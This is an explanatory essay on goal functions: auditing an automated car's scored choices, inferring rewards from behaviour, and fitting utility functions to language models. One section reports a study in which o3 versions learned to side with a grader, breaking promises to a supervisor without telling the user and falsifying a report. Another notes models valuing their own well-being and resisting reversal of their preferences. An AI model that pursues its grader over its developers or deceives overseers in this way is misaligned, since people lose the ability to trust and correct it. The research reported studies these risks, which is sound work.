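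The explanation can also be a claim about the machine, that the car braked because its software computed these scores and picked the highest. The evidence for this is in the software and the logs. The claim could be true even if the psychology behind the framework were entirely wrong, because the car uses the numbers regardless of their source.

Finally, one might mean that the function justifies the act, so that the car was right to brake. No log or survey could establish that. The car's act has a complete explanation in the second sense but, if equal injuries count equally, no justification. An act can also have a justification but no explanation in that sense. For example, a car might cross the line because a software fault kept it from detecting the line, and so save a pedestrian whom its function would have had it hit.

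### What Aliman and Kester mean by "explanatory"

In their 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester call the framework explanatory for the narrower reason that it must flag known formal inconsistencies in a moral framework, since these lead to predictable safety problems once the machine is in use. A scaffold that only described people's values would also accept an inconsistent moral framework.

A simple case is the residents' majority votes on braking, crossing the line and mounting the pavement, which went round in a circle. A record of the votes can contain all three results. A goal function can't, because the scores would have to satisfy

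U(brake) > U(cross) > U(pavement) > U(brake)

and no number is greater than itself. With a flag, the town would learn before any car was on the road that no choice of weights will fit, and which preferences conflict. It would still have to decide for itself which one to give up. Flagging is a matter of logic and leaves the values open. Aliman and Kester go further when they bar conventional utilitarian functions from high-stakes machines, which turns a warning into a ban.

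The word also reflects their Popperian view that every moral model is a conjecture, which people can test but never prove. A failed test isn't final either, because the assumptions behind the observation may be wrong. Suppose residents are outraged when a car crosses a solid line and dents a van although the road was empty. The weights may be wrong, or they may be fine and the car's camera may have mistaken a shadow for a child. To learn from the failure, people have to know which part of the machine produced it.

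Aliman and Kester hold that present-day AI can't create or understand explanations, so people have to explain the machine's acts using material it supplies.

### A report of the options the car rejected

The material consists of *counterfactuals*, the options that the car considered and rejected, which the company, auditors and courts can examine as part of the feedback loop. Aliman and Kester don't prescribe a format. With the invented weights of 10 for an injury, 3 for breaking the law and 2 for damage to property, and with the pavement as a third option, a report from the narrow street might look like this:

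| Option | Chance of injury | Breaks the law | Damages property | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the line (chosen) | 0% | yes | yes | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| Mount the pavement | 30%, to a bystander | yes | no | −3 − 3 = −6 |
| Brake in the lane | 70%, to the pedestrian | no | no | −7 |

Anyone can calculate from these figures what would have changed the choice. The car would have braked if the chance of hitting the pedestrian had been below 50%, or if the weight on breaking the law had been above 5. It would have mounted the pavement if the weight on damage had been above 3.

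Suppose the owner of the dented car sues. An expert replays the sensor recordings and concludes that the chance of injury from braking was really 40%. Braking should then have scored −4, so the car made the wrong choice by its own function, and the manufacturer's predictions were at fault. If the original estimate of 70% was correct, the owner's objection is to the weight of 2 that the legislature gave to damage. The car may also have been able to brake while steering towards the kerb inside its lane, with a 20% chance of injury and a score of −2. The car never evaluated this option, so it isn't among the rejected options in the report, and somebody has to think of it.

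The table also shows how much an injury counts without showing why. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, propose a machine that decides by weighing arguments and stores them. Their example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients and sometimes has to recharge. It receives the patients' requests but not how urgent they are, because patients might exaggerate. So for each thing a request could mean, the robot constructs an argument from a principle, such as "if this is a call for resuscitation, answer it". It weights each argument by the probability of the case and the importance of the principle, combines the arguments into a decision and stores the result, so it produces the explanation while deciding. A relative who asks why the robot left the room can dispute the principle as well as the probability.

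Baum and colleagues warn that if a machine doesn't decide in this way, the arguments somebody constructs afterwards, from outside, might be a rationalisation that doesn't reflect the machine's real reasons.

Even a true explanation can mislead people about who is responsible. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that people may blame a system that appears to give reasons for its decisions, which takes attention away from its developers, and that explanations can make the people subject to a decision seem to have had control over it. Much of this is inference, since the studies they cite found that people blame algorithms for harm whether or not the algorithms provide explanations. They mainly criticize explanations produced after the fact for opaque systems, but the car's weighted sum isn't opaque,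 because anybody can redo the arithmetic.

Someone still has to choose which counterfactuals to present first. "If the pedestrian had stayed on the pavement, the car would not have crossed" is as true as "if the damage had counted for more than 3, the car would have gone elsewhere", but the first draws attention to the pedestrian's conduct and the second to the legislature's choice of weights. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit would have an interest in which came first, which is a reason to let courts query the function themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer's selection.

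### Goals that somebody can take out and replace

All of this assumes that the car actually computed those scores and acted on the highest one, which requires its goals to be separate from its problem-solving. Aliman, Kester and colleagues, in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, use this separation to divide responsibility among the parties involved. In the town, the manufacturer would be responsible for the 70% and the legislature for the 10.

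The requirement's name resembles that of Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently across possible agents. The requirement is much weaker. As Aliman and Kester point out, it is met if there is just one kind of machine in which people can combine goals and abilities freely, so a reader who doubts Bostrom's thesis can still accept the requirement.

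*Orthogonality is expensive* describes a machine with three fully separate parts. A world model predicts the outcome of each plan, a reward function ranks the outcomes, and a planner finds the plan with the highest-ranked outcome. Engineers can replace any part without changing the others. If the car is built this way, an auditor can change the weight on breaking the law from 3 to 6 and replay the scene without retraining the car. Crossing now scores −8, the pavement −9 and braking −7, so the car brakes.

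In many learning systems, the goal function is less clearly separate from the rest of the machine. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the machine learns directly which acts tend to earn reward, without predicting their consequences. The reward shapes its behavior during training, but the finished machine no longer uses it, so changing the 3 to a 6 at that point would have no effect.

Aliman and Kester consider separation possible both in deep-learning systems, which are built on large neural networks, and in hybrid systems that plan with an explicit utility function. This is true of deep-learning systems before training, because developers can choose what to reward independently of how they build the network. But the report of rejected options requires a separation that still exists when the car is on the road.

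### The case for a hybrid car

In 2024, Gros and colleagues argued that cars relying entirely on neural networks fail this condition. Their example is Wayve, a company whose technology learns to drive from raw sensor data instead of hand-written rules. Its GAIA-1 model has over 9 billion parameters and learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London to predict what comes next. Nobody could inspect the model and find how much weight it gives to a solid line. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that engineers use explicit goals when training and testing such a network, for instance to pick training scenes with many pedestrians and to check whether the car stops at crossings. But after an accident, nobody can trace the decision well enough to explain it in court. Correcting the network is also hard, because its developers can't simply delete the influence of a bad example.

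GAIA-1 is an awkward example for this objection because it is more a learned world model than a driver. It generates video of how a scene might continue, and such a model could in principle work alongside an explicit goal function. The objection applies better to a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

The opposite approach, *symbolic* AI, uses explicit facts and rules that people can read. It is poor at recognising images, experts have to write down the knowledge at great expense, and the number of possible inferences quickly becomes unmanageable. Gros and colleagues therefore propose a *hybrid*. Neural networks identify objects, locate the car and predict how others will move. A symbolic layer above them represents the objects and their relations, plans the route and applies a separate ethical goal function. Gros and colleagues cite a planner that judges risks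 with a network of explicit facts about traffic and ran successfully in 309 simulated variations of four situations. This shows that such a planner can work, but the tests were simulated and covered far fewer situations than a car would meet in a city.

The goal function explains the machine's choice, but not how the network classified what it saw. If the network classifies the pedestrian as a shadow, the report will list braking with a 0% chance of injury. It will accurately explain the choice, but not why the network made the mistake. Equal weights in the goal function also don't guarantee equal protection. Gros and colleagues worry that a network trained mostly on white people would detect darker-skinned pedestrians less reliably, although the evidence they give comes from facial recognition. Even if a town had removed a prejudiced discount from its function, a similar disparity could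 remain in how reliably its cars detect people.

As of 2026, some self-driving car companies keep perception, prediction and planning as stages that engineers can inspect separately, while others train one network from sensors to steering. Separate stages help, but the proposal of Gros and colleagues also needs a planner that uses weights that a society has chosen and that somebody outside the company can change.

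The acts of agents built on language models are harder to explain by a goal function. Their developers describe the desired behaviour in prose and train a network towards it, largely by rewarding good answers. While the agent works, no component holds a score for each option. An agent can write out a table of options and scores on request, but nothing in its construction ensures that it used the table to choose. Gros and colleagues also claimed that deep learning struggles with abstract reasoning. That claim is outdated, since language models now do a great deal of it, but better reasoning doesn't make an agent's goals any easier to find.

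### Whether a trained system pursues what its makers rewarded

The reward used to train a machine explains how it came to act as it does, but may not describe what it now pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. A car trained only on streets where pedestrians stepped out from the right might similarly learn to swerve left whenever anything appears on that side. A report based on the reward weights used in training would attribute a swerve to the risk of injury, even though the car would also have swerved for a plastic bag.

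During training, an automated process called the *grader* scores a language model's answers. Højmark and colleagues study the more troubling possibility that a model might learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards, instead of what its developers intended. They call this *reward-seeking*. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts identically to one with the intended aim, so no record of good behaviour distinguishes them. They act differently when the two aims conflict. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a model that answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and some stray text suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones.

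The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, created such conflicts deliberately. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They made two copies of a version and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The documents had to set the grader against the leadership because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that its developers want it too.

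Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

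The late version sided with the grader in both columns, and the gap between them grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on four versions from the same run. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, rose during training. When the documents set users, the leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

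The trend calls for caution because it comes from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short programming problems, and the rise was small or uncertain on some of them. Training on invented documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. The method did pass a check on two models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one of them, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, compared with 2. The method did less well on a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The change between versions is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one gap.

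Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. This awareness doesn't show that the model was pursuing the grader's approval.

Suppose a developer rewards honesty, and a model like the late version of o3 keeps its promise. An explanation based on the training objective would be that honesty scored higher than finishing the task. This fits the act, but it wrongly implies that the model would still keep its promises if the grader changed while the developers still wanted honesty. Under those conditions, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. A better explanation refers to what the model had learned about the grader. That may still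 be an explanation by a goal function, but nobody wrote this function down, so somebody would have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

The model's written reasoning can't be relied on to explain its acts. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, the late version wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that its grade would probably depend on passing the tests. It then made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The reasoning matches the act in this case, but the researchers note that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing about them, and that what it writes often has no clear connection to what it does.

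Aliman and Kester's condition excludes a machine like o3, so none of this refutes them. It does mean that rewarding a network according to a function doesn't satisfy the condition. For a hybrid car, an auditor can easily check the explanation by changing the 3 to a 6 and replaying the scene. If the car still crosses the line, the explanation was false. o3 has no such number to change, so Højmark and colleagues had to train two copies of the model for every comparison, and they reworked the invented documents and the training method extensively before the results became reliable.

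## Inferring a goal function from a machine's behaviour

The tests on o3 compared aims that the researchers had picked beforehand. Often an observer has no such list and nobody wrote a goal function for the system, but the observer wants to know which values would fit its behaviour. This is the purely descriptive case, since the observer isn't proposing that the system ought to have those values.

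The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with a policy and looking for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two uses in mind, modelling how people and animals learn and giving an artificial agent a reward function that makes it succeed at a task. Engineers have since inferred reward functions from expert demonstrations and used them to guide self-driving vehicles in places the experts never drove. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the goal is imitation, the inferred reward function need not match what the demonstrators cared about, as long as it helps the machine imitate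 them. It does need to match when an observer wants to learn an agent's actual goals.

The observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent chooses acts given its reward function. Common models assume that the agent always picks the best act, or that it picks better acts more often, as in the logit model.

### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Even with the right behavioural model, many reward functions usually fit. Some of the differences between them, such as doubling every reward, are harmless.

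Goal functions that fit the same observed behaviour can predict different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an observer sees the automated car cross the line on the narrow street, where braking has a 70% chance of injuring the pedestrian. One possible function scores an injury at −10 and crossing at −5, so braking has an expected score of −7. Another ignores injuries and scores braking itself at −7 and crossing at −5. Because the expected scores are the same, the observer can't tell from this street alone whether the car avoids injuries or avoids braking. A street where braking has only a 40% chance of causing an injury would distinguish the two functions. The first would score braking at −4, so the car would brake, while the second would still score it at −7, so the car would cross.

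Later research has worked out how far behaviour determines the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that choose noisily in one fixed environment. Apart from situations the agents never reach, their behaviour determines the reward only up to *potential shaping*, meaning changes to the reward that later cancel out. If a car loses 5 points on entering a tunnel and regains them on leaving, its total for the trip and its driving stay the same. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the whole transition, as Aliman and Kester do, and find structure that earlier analyses of R(s) and R(s, a) had missed. The confusion between injuries and braking is an example of this structure, because it concerns which part of the transition earns the score.

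Observing an agent in several environments can help an observer infer its reward, depending on how the environments differ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that if the environments respond differently enough to the agent's actions, the inferred reward will work in new environments even if the observer hasn't fully identified the agent's reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grid worlds with the same kinds of cell in different layouts. A reward learned in the first layout works in both, but one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

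An observer who can't arrange more environments can still report which possibilities remain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which reward functions each kind of data leaves possible, without adding assumptions to narrow them to one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to prediction. An agent's past behaviour may fit many models of how the world works, so the paper examines which acts the agent might take in a new situation under any of them. Similarly, an observer who has seen the car only on the first street should predict that it might brake or cross on the second.

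### An agent that always turns left

A harder problem arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Suppose a machine turns left at every junction. At least three readings fit:

| Reading | Score for left | Score for right | How the machine chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the highest score |
| Perfectly irrational | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | turns left whatever the scores |

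Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*. A reading of the machine pairs a planner p with a reward function R, and it fits the policy π whenever p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. Observing the machine at more junctions doesn't help, because the three readings predict the same behaviour at every junction.

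Preferring the simplest reading does not rule out the perfectly irrational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. The perfectly irrational reading puts a minus sign in front of both, so it is about as simple as the rational one. The same change turns any realistic account of a person's values into one that is about as short, on which the person wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

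Realistic readings are also likely to be longer than silly ones. A silly reading needs little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic one has to record which of a person's choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims about silly and reversed readings for any reasonable programming language, but only conjecture that realistic readings are longer, supporting this with informal arguments.

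They conclude that inferring values requires *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They present this as an example of Hume's point that "is" doesn't imply "ought". The comparison is loose, since what a person wants seems to be a fact about that person. But calling some of the person's choices mistakes does require a standard that doesn't come from the choices themselves. The weights from the Dutch experiment also depend on such a standard. If participants had systematically picked the option they liked less, every weight estimated from the same data would have the wrong sign.

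People make these assumptions all the time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Nobody infers that the student wanted to lose sleep and then miss it. Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases computationally from simulated agents moving around a grid. To exclude the reversed reading, they either assumed that the agents were close to optimal or supplied the true rewards for some tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network they used as a planner was so inexact that it reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

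Looking inside a machine doesn't necessarily reveal its goal function. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine whose whole algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. With the same code, the machine may value doing what the switch indicates, or it may value only the first button and malfunction whenever somebody touches the switch.

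The ambiguity is harmless for pure prediction, because every reading that fits implies the same behaviour. It matters when somebody wants to help the machine get what it values or to improve its reasoning. If engineers replaced the left-turning machine's planner with a perfectly rational one, the machine would keep turning left under the first reading and start turning right under the second.

### The intentional stance

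The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that attributing goals to a system is justified if it helps predict what the system will do. An observer who takes what he called the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, somebody playing against a chess program can often predict its reply by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, without having seen its code.

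The stance starts by assuming rationality, which is the assumption Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. Oesterheld's method of assigning probabilities to utility functions also makes this assumption, by imagining a roughly rational chooser. The assumption rules out the interpretation that the left-turning machine prefers to turn right. But it gives little support to the interpretation that the machine values turning left, because "it always turns left" predicts the behaviour just as well without mentioning values.

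Usefulness for prediction comes in degrees, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn it into a number. Inverse reinforcement learning asks which goal a system has, while they ask how far the system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given goal. For a single decision, their measure is

MEG = max over β of E[ log P_β(act) − log(1/n) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and n is the number of acts available. P_β(act) is the probability that an agent picks the act if it chooses in proportion to exp(β × expected utility), so β again sets how closely choices follow the scores. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The formula compares how well the goal predicts the system's acts with how well random guessing does, using the β at which the goal predicts them best.

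In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best β is log 2, or about 0.69, because an agent with that β also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

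A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such scores a minus sign. They leave the sign out because they want to measure how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident.

The result depends heavily on what the observer measures. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for some goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong thing.

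The score is also lower when the goal is easier to reach. In a simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area an agent had to reach from one square to four. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

The measure also covers only situations in which somebody observes the system. The game-playing program that learned to run right would look just as directed towards the coin until somebody moved the coin. MacDermott and colleagues think that such interventions, or inspecting a network's internal workings, might separate true goals from accidental ones. The most ambitious hope for descriptive research, as mattmacdermott describes it, is to identify whatever goals a system has from the weights of a neural network or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel.

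### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can also ask language models directly which outcomes they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They described two outcomes in each question and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

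They then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the standardised gap into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model picks the better outcome about 84% of the time. This is close to the logit model, except that each outcome also has its own degree of randomness.

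If a model's answers were arbitrary, no utility function would predict them well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, as agents that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions do. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

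Some of the fitted values were ones no developer would have chosen. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. The model's fitted utilities also placed its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The ratio between lives isn't fixed, though. On a logarithmic curve, going from 100 lives to 1,000 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10, and if a differs between two countries, the ratio changes with the number of lives.

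Different models' utilities also became more alike as the models got larger, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Larger models were more averse to power based on force, but also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't evidence that the models would resist retraining.

"Utility Engineering" concludes that value systems have emerged in large language models. It then moves from description to prescription by proposing to rewrite the models' utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

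### Do the preferences carry over?

The first doubt is that the format of the questions may have produced the preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the countries from the exchange-rate analysis with and without a neutral answer. A hierarchy of countries appeared when the model had to take a side, which the paper presents as a limitation of forced choices. This weakens the claim that GPT-4o holds a firm view about the worth of Japanese and American lives, but the leaning still matters because a machine sometimes has to choose.

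The consistency itself has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven of them, asking about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted functions predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and none of the 28 fell below 88.9%.

The next experiment tested whether the preferences motivate the models. For a competition, each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other language models compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which. If preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for high-ranked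 outcomes should have been better.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a contest with nothing at stake.

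Zhou and Ackerman infer that these preferences aren't desires of the kind that move animals, and that preferences that look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first inference is well supported for the tasks they tested, though they didn't include the most capable models. The second needs more care, because the experiment measured how well a model works, and a model can also do harm by choosing badly between two options. Cleo might write an equally good essay whichever charity stood to gain, and still give all her money to one of them. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

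*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, reports that when an agentic task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. The effect of a model's preferences on its effort may therefore depend on the task, and failing to find it in short pieces of writing doesn't show that it is absent in longer projects.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured models' preferences with 15 standard instruments and then had the models play three games in which private and common interests conflict, such as a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everybody. The preferences from the instruments didn't consistently predict how the models played. But functions fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others, so there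 was something stable in the models' play that the instruments missed.

Abels and colleagues estimate a model's values and its errors together. Their utility function has terms for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters allow for a player that neglects the future, plans only one step ahead, repeats itself or sometimes chooses at random. A player that takes too much from a shared resource may be selfish, or may have failed to foresee that the resource would run out, and this method can in principle tell the two apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, but the method gets an answer by considering only players that are trying, however badly, to raise their utility.

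The fitted function may also describe a role the model is playing rather than the model as a whole. Abels and colleagues instructed models to play 24 characters with different priorities. The inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, but diverged from them in ways that depended on the model and the game. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities to two models' choices between tasks and found a direction in their internal activity that predicted those utilities. Pushing the activity along that direction changed what the models chose. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because it connects the function to something inside the model that affects its choices. But if the preferences change with the persona, an observer who fits a function to the default assistant can't assume it still holds when a user assigns the model another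 persona.

### What an observer may do with the result

An observer who fits a function to the driving records of a town's cars can use it to predict what the cars will do on streets like those in the records. Before using it to predict what they will do on an unusual street, the observer should check whether other functions that fit the records equally well predict different behaviour there.

The observer can also compare two manufacturers' cars, or the same car before and after an update. A comparison is often more reliable than an absolute figure, because a mistaken assumption about how the cars choose may distort both results in the same way. The comparison should use ratios between weights, because the size of each weight also depends on how consistently the car chooses.

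The inferred function can also serve as a warning. If it assigns −6.5 to injuries to Roma pedestrians and −10 to injuries to other pedestrians, somebody may have given the Roma injuries less weight out of prejudice, or the cameras may detect some people less reliably. The observer doesn't need to know which explanation is correct before asking the manufacturer to investigate.

A reassuring result deserves less trust than an alarming one. If the inferred goal function gives all injuries equal weight, the cars may weigh them equally, or they may never have faced a situation where unequal weights would change their behaviour. Likewise, the behaviour of a reward-seeking language model fits an honest goal function perfectly as long as its grader rewards honesty.

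A good fit does not show that the inferred values are right. If a goal function that gives less weight to Roma pedestrians predicts the cars' behaviour perfectly, the observer has only learned how the cars treat people.
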